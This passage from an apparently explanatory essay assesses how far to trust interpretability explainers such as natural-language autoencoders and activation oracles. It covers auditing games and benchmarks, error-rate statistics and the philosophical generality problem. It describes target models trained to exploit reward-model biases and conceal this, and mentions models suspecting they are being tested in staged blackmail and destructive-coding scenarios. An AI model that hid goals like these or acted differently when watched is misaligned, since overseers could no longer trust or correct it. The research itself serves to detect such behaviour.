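The objective concerned the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training in place of a human. The researchers first trained the target model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this, so they knew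 both its odd behaviours and their common cause.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the earlier paper on this target model. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish in its final report that the target knew its preferences were documented flaws in reward models. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

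Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and under 3% of the time with other tools, so a lucky win is unlikely. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But when auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented paper, searching worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing. NLAs did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours, but did help them connect those behaviours to a common cause.

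There are three reasons to be careful with this result as a record of how well NLAs read activations:

- **The NLA may have known the answer already.** The researchers built it from the target model itself, as they would when auditing a real model, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the invented paper. They interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. That is fine for an auditor, who only wants to find the objective. But an explanation that mentions reward-model bias might come from the NLA's own memory and not from the activation it is supposed to describe. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles don't have this problem, because they were built from models without the secret.
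- **The researchers knew where to look.** They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific preferences but not reward models.
- **The definition of a win changed.** An earlier rubric gave too little credit to auditors who found the cause through the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to correct this. They then adjusted the rubric until the judge model agreed with two authors on 22 reports. The correction is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that NLAs provide.

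How researchers plant a trait also affects how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on models with many different hidden behaviours. On models trained with synthetic documents and then with demonstrations of not confessing, tools that read activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned the behaviour from example conversations, the success rate was about 34% and these tools barely changed it. The strongest black-box tools did better even where the activation-reading tools helped most. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds differences among models with the same kind of planted trait. Models with a gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Models with a racial bias revealed more if they had learned the biased task more accurately (a correlation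 of 0.49). A success rate on one model organism therefore depends as much on how that organism was trained as on the explainer. Testers can separate the two effects only by using many organisms trained in different ways.

### Circuits built from programs

With a planted objective, researchers know what a model should have learned but not which components carry it out. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid this problem by using networks made from programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, builds on an earlier collection of such networks, which other researchers created in two steps. They first used a compiler to turn a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Compiled weights look nothing like those of a trained network, so the researchers then trained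 a second, more natural-looking network to do each step of the computation in a known component, and penalised it for using any other components.

One program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the corresponding network, an MLP detects whether the current letter is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the MLP's signal over all positions so far. The correct explanation of each component follows from the program, so nobody has to interpret the network to find it.

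AgenticInterpBench has 84 of these circuits, with 163 components in total. An explainer receives a circuit's components and five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. It has to give each component one of five role tags, describe in a sentence what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models score the descriptions, and the lower score counts.

Khan and colleagues also built an agent for the job, called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). For each component, it writes and runs code to observe the component's behaviour, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. For the MLP above, it replaced the component's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and the network then behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed. If a test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE tries another, up to three in total. It sees the five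 possible tags only after it has finished with all the components, so they can't shape its hypotheses. The researchers ran it with four different language models:

| Model running HYVE | Correct role tag | Quality of role description (0 to 1) | Correct task description | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
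| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the five tags apply only to attention heads and three only to MLPs, and the explainer has the component's type, which narrows its choice. Of the 43 attention heads, 32 have the tag "aggregator", and of the 120 MLPs, 72 have the tag "mapper". Someone who knew these counts could always give the most common tag for each type and be right in 104 of 163 cases, or 64%, without running any experiments. HYVE didn't have the counts, so it couldn't have used this strategy deliberately. But Qwen's 67% is barely above that figure, and its descriptions were mostly wrong. The written descriptions are a better test, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

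The task descriptions have a different weakness, since an agent can often work out the task from the five examples. HYVE is even instructed to go by the examples if they conflict with what it has found in the network. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Both got about 77% of the task descriptions right. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. So a correct description of what a circuit does is weak evidence that the explainer found out how the circuit does it.

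The researchers also tried HYVE without its testing stage, using the first hypothesis directly in the explanation. Task accuracy fell by between 1 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Testing therefore helps, but HYVE keeps most of its accuracy without it. Khan and colleagues rightly say that nobody should accept an untested guess as an explanation of a mechanism, even when it turns out to be correct. They found that the stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed when they had to test them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less likely to settle the question.

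The paper lists several limits. HYVE is given the circuit and doesn't have to find it, the circuits are smaller and more orderly than those in ordinary language models, and the results reflect only one agent design. The paper also tests HYVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, to see whether the results hold in a naturally trained model. The reference answers were worked out by hand, using interventions, and three people graded the descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but Gemini's drop from first place to a clear last is hard to attribute to chance.

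### Circuits that people have already explained

Researchers can also test an explainer on a naturally trained network if people have already worked out one of its circuits. Haklay and colleagues gave their Claude-based research agent six such circuits from published papers. Two complete the sentence about Mary and John, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. Of the other four, one finishes a span of years with a later year, one forms acronyms, one recalls the colour of an object, and one tracks which object is in which box. The papers sort each circuit's components into two to seven groups by function. GPT-5, acting as the judge, read the agent's explanation of each component and chose the published group that best fitted the explanation. The agent scored a point if the component belonged to that group.

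The difficulty of this test varies a lot from circuit to circuit. In a circuit with seven groups, a random choice is right one time in seven. The circuit for spans of years has only two groups, one containing all of its MLPs and the other all of its attention heads, so an agent could get a perfect score just by knowing which kind of component it was looking at.

The agent rarely matched the published explanations perfectly, but it came close enough to look competitive with human experts. A much simpler "one-shot" baseline did too, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results, explained each component in a single pass, and could not run its own experiments. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over the whole study and did no better overall than this baseline.

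One explanation is that the extra experiments were useless. Haklay and colleagues think the scoring is at fault, because it covers only the final explanation. The agent did run sensible tests, such as checking whether a head that picks out the recipient of a gift also works when the giver is a company. A score based on agreement with a published sentence gives no credit for learning where a component's behaviour stops. Both explanations are probably partly true, and this kind of test can't show how much each contributes.

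The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete, as with the "previous-token head" that fitted its label in only 42% of passages. Another example is the circuit that tracks boxes, where the original paper describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples to see whether each one attended to the correct object, whether its output favoured a wrong object, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely. Several didn't fit the description. The original paper also puts the same head in three of its four groups.

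A more serious problem is that the AI may remember the published answer. The circuit for the Mary sentence is famous among researchers, and papers about it were probably in the training data of both Claude and GPT-5. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the circuit without running any experiments, it listed exactly the published heads for four of the six groups, and for a fifth it listed them along with two extra heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The agent's ordinary output showed no sign of this, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said that it didn't know the research, but it guessed an overall method close to the published one. So few circuits have been studied well that an informed guess can come close to the published answer.

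To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α at 0 the agent sees the real results, and with α at 1 it sees only noise. Both the agent and the one-shot system got much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they must have been using the results, because a system that only recited the paper would do equally well at every level. Below 0.7 the noise made little difference, perhaps because the pattern was still visible or because memory filled in what the noise had hidden. An agent that already knows which roles to expect needs only a faint pattern to pick the right one, but it would not have that advantage on a circuit nobody has studied.

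Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that decide which tokens a head attends to, and separately the weights that decide what information it passes on. After each swap, they measure how much the model's next-token predictions change, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure. They average the two results to get the distance between the heads.

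These distances can show whether an explainer has grouped the right heads together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 for a head that clearly belongs in its group and negative for one that would fit better elsewhere. Across five of the circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's were about the same. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. In Pythia-160M there was no such relationship.

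A memorised answer scores well on this measure only if the network actually behaves that way, which is an improvement. However, the measure tests only how the explainer groups components, not how it describes them. An explainer that correctly put three name-copying heads together and then described them as comma detectors would get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept, and it would have to be combined with a test of the descriptions.

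### Clean answers and realistic cases

Circuits built from programs give the clearest answers because the program determines what every component does. An explainer is also unlikely to have read about these particular circuits during training. Khan and colleagues left out two circuits for the Mary sentence because agents might remember them. *Pando* (2026) gets similarly exact answers by training a language model to follow a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no tests on its input. It scores agents on how well they predict the model's decisions for new inputs. It also prevents agents from recovering the rule from the model's written answers alone, which closes the loophole that Claude Code used.

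*Pando* gives up realism for this control, but argues that failures are still informative because a method that struggles with a simple planted rule is unlikely to manage a real audit. This is mostly convincing, though a failure isn't conclusive, since a tool developed for ordinary text might fail on an artificial rule for reasons that wouldn't arise in an audit. Success is even less informative, as Gemini's results on Llama-3-8B suggest.

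Published circuits come from naturally trained networks, which ought to make them more realistic test cases. But most are from small, old models, the published explanations contain errors, and the best-known circuit is already in the explainers' training data, so an explainer could recall the answer instead of working it out. Newly discovered circuits would avoid that last problem for a while, but each would take months of expert work.

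The tests with planted objectives come closest to real use. The target model hides something, the auditor doesn't know what to look for, and success means reaching a conclusion that a company could act on. But these objectives come from narrow, deliberate training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find them also helps with behaviour that arises naturally. The tests also grade whole investigations, not single explanations. A company choosing an explainer for its audits should give most weight to its results on planted objectives, across models trained in several different ways. Circuits built from programs are a better starting point for checking whether an explainer's individual statements about components are true.

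## What a success rate says about the next explanation

An auditor reading a new explanation wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but a success rate covers only explanations that someone has already graded. She can use statistics for part of the inference from the graded cases to the new one, but she also has to decide which graded cases the new one resembles, which is harder.

### A record without errors

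Suppose an explainer has made no mistakes in *n* test cases. It may still be fallible, because a fallible explainer sometimes gets through a short test by luck. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, its chance of making no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Medical statisticians face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive an upper bound on the rate in such cases. For a 95% bound, one sets the chance of a clean record to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

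*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives a bound of 2.95% for 100 cases and 0.99% for 300. An explainer with an error rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut for *n* above 30, when surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

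The formula also implies that testers need about 3,000 cases without an error to show that an explainer errs less than once in 1,000 cases. AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark of circuits built from programs, has 163 components, so even a perfect score on it would not rule out an error rate of 1.8%.

Both numbers depend on the cases being independent, and test cases often aren't. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested each oracle on 6,000 combinations of secret word, prompt and question, but there were only 20 secret words. If an oracle had been right every time, *n* = 6,000 would give a bound of 0.05%. But for predicting how it would do on a new word, *n* is closer to 20 and the bound is 14%.

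The new case must also come from the same population as the old ones. For example, 300 correct answers about small models with planted secrets give a 1% bound on the error rate for more models of that kind, but no bound for a newly trained frontier model.

The bound is also a cautious upper limit on the error rate, not a prediction of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that people who choose such bounds out of caution can make worse decisions when they use them in later calculations. Suppose a company must choose between an explainer with 20 flawless cases and human reviewers who err 10% of the time. If it compares that 10% with the explainer's bound of 14%, it will choose the humans. But a Bayesian who starts by treating all error rates as equally likely would put the probability that the explainer gets the next case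 wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* flawless cases, which is 4.5% here. Another common "neutral" starting point gives 2.4%.

Winkler and colleagues note that neutral starting points can give conflicting advice, and they recommend using whatever real information is available. Much of the information about explainers is discouraging. A tester who treats her experience with earlier tools as ten cases with four errors would expect an error rate of 4 in 30, or 13%, and would keep the human reviewers. Twenty cases are too few to settle the choice, whichever method the company uses.

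### Rare traits and false alarms

A single success rate also lumps together two kinds of error. An explainer that looks for hidden goals can miss a real one, or it can report one that isn't there. Suppose that it catches 90% of hidden goals and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. What an alarm is worth then depends on how common hidden goals are, as the results for 10,000 models show:

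| | Half the models have a hidden goal | One in 100 has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 15% |
| Share of unflagged models with a hidden goal | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

The explainer is equally good in both columns. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher in the column where most of its alarms are false, because nearly all the models there are clean and it is usually right about clean models.

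An alarm from this explainer multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the 15% in the table. A second alarm, from a tool with the same error rates whose mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, would raise the probability to 77%. So an alarm that is probably false can still be a very good reason to look further. For a single alarm to be right 90% of the time when one model in 100 has a hidden goal, the explainer's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the explainer on about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

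Tests with planted secrets often can't measure a false-alarm rate. In Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word test, for instance, all 20 target models had a secret word, so the oracle was never tested on a model without one.

Some indirect evidence is available for suspected testing. NLA explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of Anthropic's tests for destructive coding actions, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If false alarms were no more likely in a test than in a real conversation, at most about one in 16 of the alarms in those tests would be false. This estimate may not apply to the Kyle transcript, because the explainer may have reacted to the contrived plot rather than to the target model's suspicion. Real conversations rarely have such plots, so their false-alarm rate may be far too low for Kyle.

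### Which past cases count

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, consider it fatal to process reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events that produced her belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and the chain belongs to endlessly many types. These include seeing and judging a tree by its leaves. Because a window pane is solid, they also include identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type must be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified.

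Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing types, because without one, anyone could pick the type that gives the verdict they want in each case. The rule must also produce sensible verdicts, and it must not adopt a rival theory by sorting beliefs according to whether they have good evidence.

Statisticians have a similar problem choosing a reference class, the group of past cases whose success rate they apply to a new case. The Kyle report belongs to the class of all NLA explanations, the class of claims about what a model suspects, and the much smaller class of such claims about staged blackmail plots. The explainer may have a different success rate in each.

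An explainer's overall success rate can differ greatly from its success rate on one kind of case. Suppose an explainer is right in 950 of 1,000 test cases, 40 of which concern deception. It could be right in 930 of the other 960 cases but only 20 of those 40, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. An auditor who relied on the 95% average for a claim about deception would then be badly misled. The explainer could even be wrong in all 40 deception cases, since a 95% average allows 50 errors.

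Using only the 40 relevant cases avoids this problem but leaves less evidence. With 20 of 40 correct, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 66%. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. A perfect score on the 40 deception cases would therefore give an upper bound on the error rate of about 7%, compared with 0.3% for a perfect score on all 1,000. If only five of the 40 involved a model hiding something from its own developers, the error rate for such cases could still be as high as 45% after a perfect score on those five.

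*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) describes two ways to choose the wrong class when calculating a success rate, both named by Feldman. If the class is too broad, beliefs of obviously different quality get the same rating (the no-distinction problem). If it is so narrow that it contains only the case at hand, the success rate is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false (the single-case problem), so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet know whether the belief is true.

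### Proposed solutions to the generality problem

One proposal is to use everyday types, such as seeing or remembering. Conee and Feldman object that these are too broad. A quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has a particular number of leaves. Olsson replies that people may agree on types more than philosophers suppose. He draws on research in which people naming things overwhelmingly say "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and viewers largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done.

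This may work for eyesight, but people have no settled everyday vocabulary for the outputs of an activation oracle. Even if auditors agreed on one, their agreement wouldn't show that the categories predict errors.

Other philosophers look to psychology for the right types. Alston proposed using the mental function that actually produced the belief, specified as narrowly as possible. Conee and Feldman reply with an example of two people who identify an elm from the same distinctive notches on a leaf. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and believes for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have those notches, so a type defined as starting from exactly those notches and ending in the belief that the tree is an elm is perfectly reliable for both of them, although Jones's belief is silly.

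Lyons's more recent version specifies the algorithm together with the conditions that affect how well it works, such as lighting for vision. For an explainer, the conditions include the layer that supplies the activations. Torrielli and colleagues tested their oracle on activations from all 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. It did no better than guessing before layer 28 and reached 38% accuracy at layer 51, so a success rate for that oracle means almost nothing unless the layer is specified.

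Beebe's solution is closest to what a statistician would do. It starts with the broadest class of cases that use the same procedure, divides it by any feature that changes the success rate, and stops when no further division does. The result is the broadest class containing the new case in which the remaining differences are irrelevant to success. Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or divides the cases until only true or only false beliefs are left. This objection is serious for a definition of justification but less serious for an auditor, because she runs out of test cases long before she reaches that point. However, she can only divide cases by features she has thought of. She should also choose those features before she sees the results, since anyone who divides 1,000 cases in enough ways will find some group of 40 with a bad score by chance.

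Heller denies that a fixed rule chooses the type and says that context determines it. Conee and Feldman doubt that context always singles out one type. For explainers, though, context helps narrow the choice. An auditor deciding whether to discount a test result needs to know how often reports of suspicion are right in tests like that one, and the explainer's accuracy on film reviews doesn't matter to her.

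Some reliabilists answer that their opponents face the generality problem, too. Comesaña argues that every theory has to say what a belief is based on, and that doing so raises the same difficulty. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, replies that evidentialism faces no parallel problem. Bishop (2010), in *Why the Generality Problem Is Everybody's Problem*, argues that people who hold a belief because they know their method is reliable have to say why the reliability of that method counts, rather than that of the countless other types their reasoning belongs to. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that every theory of justification needs a solution.

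An auditor who cites a track record is in the position Bishop describes, whichever theory of justification is right. Even if she is an evidentialist and treats the record as one piece of evidence among others, she has to choose which record to use.

Goldman suggests that people can manage without a precise answer. In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at the gym and concludes that she has a reliable technique, though he can't describe it. That seems right as long as she keeps shooting from the same spots. If she moves to the halfway line, Henry needs to know whether distance matters, and he can't work that out from her 80% success rate.

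In a footnote, Olsson makes the more useful concession that nobody needs a unique type if the candidates are all reliable or all unreliable. An auditor can apply this by calculating the explainer's success rate in every reference class she considers reasonable. If it scores above 95% in all of them, with enough cases in each, she doesn't have to choose among them. If the rates range from 50% to 97%, as in the deception example, the record alone can't justify believing the explanation. The record supports the Kyle report even less, because the report's narrowest class contains no cases with known answers.

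The right class can also change over time. Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than 20 years ago, which raises the question of which years to count. Explainers change far more often than a person's eyesight does, because developers keep updating them, and each update casts some doubt on the earlier record.

### Confidence in single answers

If each of an oracle's answers came with a trustworthy probability of being right, users might not have to look for similar past cases. Torrielli and colleagues tested how close four current oracles come to this. The oracles read models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and had to name secret words.

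The researchers measured confidence in five ways. They took the probability that the oracle assigned to the word it wrote. They sampled 20 answers to the same question and used the share that agreed on the most common word. They asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They measured the probability it gave to the label "very high" from a list of five. Finally, they had the oracle score all 20 candidate words instead of answering in free text, and used the probability of the top-scoring word.

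A confidence score can be good in two respects. It is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a calibration error of 0 is perfect. A score should also separate right answers from wrong ones, which they measured with AUC (0.5 is guessing). Across the four oracles, the results were:

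| Source of confidence | Accuracy of answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

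The oracles' stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. For a target model whose secret was "blue", an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Scoring the candidates worked much better. For every oracle, the more confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time. Scoring also raised accuracy, because oracles writing freely wasted many answers on words such as "secret" or "password". When an oracle's free answer named none of the 20 words, scoring found the right one in a third to a half of cases.

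These results are useful, but they don't narrow the reference class to a single answer. A calibrated score of 80% is a success rate for the class of answers that received about that score. This class is more informative than an overall average because it is narrower and the oracle's own computation determines which answers belong to it. But it still mixes easy words with hard ones. The oracle for Qwen3-8B recovered "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B never recovered "wave" or "song".

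To test whether calibration carries over to new words, the researchers also adjusted the scores using half the words and checked them on the other half. When the score was the probability of the written word, the Qwen3-8B oracle had an error of 0.13 on new words after a standard adjustment, compared with 0.02 when the same words appeared in both halves. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle's error was 0.03 either way. Each comparison used only one random split of 20 words, so the difference between the two oracles may be partly due to chance.

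The best method also needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have. If the true answer isn't on her list, the method will still choose one of the others, and its probabilities will add up to 100%. For cases without a list or labelled examples, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide which answers to check by hand first. This is sensible, and much more modest than believing an answer because its score is high.

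### Blind spots for particular concepts

Confidence scores are least useful when an explainer has learned to overlook something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva produced oracles with this fault while testing whether an oracle can specialize. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and a base oracle on the original model's. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf".

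When the target models were giving hints, the base oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret did worst, at 35%. The failure depended on the word rather than on the target model. On a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model with the secret "leaf" gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.01 and "moon" 0.24 from the same activations. The base oracle gave them 0.06 and 0.32.

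The missing word seems to have been present in the oracle's own activations. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of five secrets the target model had, and was right about 93% of the time, although it may partly have recognised the individual target models. In a more convincing test, removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

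The cause is less certain. A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in nearly all the activations used to train the oracle, so the trace didn't help distinguish one training question from another, and the oracle learned to ignore it. This fits the results for target models trained half on the word game and half on ordinary chat, where the gap between the different-secret and same-secret oracles shrank from 36 points to about 7.

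The blind oracles' confidence wasn't noticeably low. In one typical comparison, the "leaf" oracle assigned a probability of 0.86 to its top answer and only 0.28 to "leaf", while the base oracle assigned 0.80 to its own top answer and 0.63 to "leaf". An auditor who treated low confidence as a warning would have trusted the wrong oracle slightly more.

The more concepts a test covers, the more its average hides such a gap. An oracle that finds its own training word 35% of the time and every other word 71% of the time would average 64% on a test of five words. On a test of 100 words it would average 70.6%, and nobody would notice the low score on the training word. Adding concepts usually improves a test, but here it helps only if the testers also publish the score for each concept.

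The experiment covers one small model and five words. The effect nearly vanished for target models trained to refuse to discuss their secret, with the three kinds of oracle scoring 44%, 39% and 37% on requests for a hint. It also isn't inevitable for other explainers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their NLA from the model with the planted objective, and it still helped auditors find that objective. But the possibility matters for audits, because a goal that shapes everything a model does would be present throughout the training of any explainer built on that model's activations. Auditors can use an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model, like the base oracle that did best in this experiment, if the goal came from a late stage of training, but if it arose during the model's original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

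## How a single explanation is checked

When an explainer's track record is poor or covers the wrong kind of case, an auditor can still test an individual explanation. She can use it to predict when part of the network will be active. She can change the network and see whether its behaviour shifts as the explanation implies. She can also try to rebuild the original activation from the explanation's text. A false explanation can pass each of these checks, though for different reasons.

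### Predicting activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the prediction check at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passages that activated the neuron most strongly, chosen from 50,000, and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to.
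2. A second language model, the simulator, sees the label and some test passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predicted activations *s* with the real activations *a* by computing their correlation over all *n* tokens:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*)(*s*ᵢ − mean of *s*) / (σₐσₛ)

Here σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly as the real activations do, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most labels scored poorly, but OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8.

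Researchers now often use a version of this check that takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The descriptions scored 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary network and 0.866 for neurons in a network designed to be interpretable.

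An explanation with a large error can still get a high score if the test passages don't expose the error. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI score used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score although half of what it predicts is wrong.

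Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the real labels that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences written to expose both kinds of error. The neurons responded to only 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and 50% of the phrases they responded to fell outside those labels.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the choice of score matters as much as the choice of passages. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to pets. If raters look only at images that activate it, the label "animal" gets a perfect score, because every pet is an animal. If they look only at images that fit the label, "dog" gets a perfect score, because the neuron responds to every dog. Oikarinen and colleagues made correct labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether each of 18 scores fell. Only five passed both tests, including correlation, but correlation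 failed when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which is how the OpenAI team obtained its more encouraging results.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Even an accurate label may describe something trivial. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, which left the models unable to do anything useful. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the random and the original models, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels. In the main test, a language model used the label to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage were the right ones.

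In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores. Labels scored close to chance only in a control where the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of each word. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so a feature can respond reliably to a single word, and a label naming that word is correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

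The score therefore measures how well a label matches a feature's activity, and is not evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it. This matters most for simple labels, because a feature that responds only to single words would be unlikely to score well with a label such as "the speaker is hiding something" if the test passages expressed the idea in many different ways. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a randomised copy of the same network, which seems a minimum requirement for anyone who reports an average score.

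### Changing the network

Predicting a neuron's activations also doesn't show what the neuron does for the rest of the network. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Its activations could be the same in both cases, so researchers have to intervene on the network to find out which it does.

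Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an explainer reports that a particular activation represents Texas. An auditor can test this by ablation, which means removing the supposed information. She might set the relevant part of the activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should have trouble answering "Austin". But the model might also fail because the ablation damaged it, especially if she used zero and that part of the activation is never zero in normal use. And even if the explanation is right, the model might still answer "Austin" because another part of the network holds the same information.

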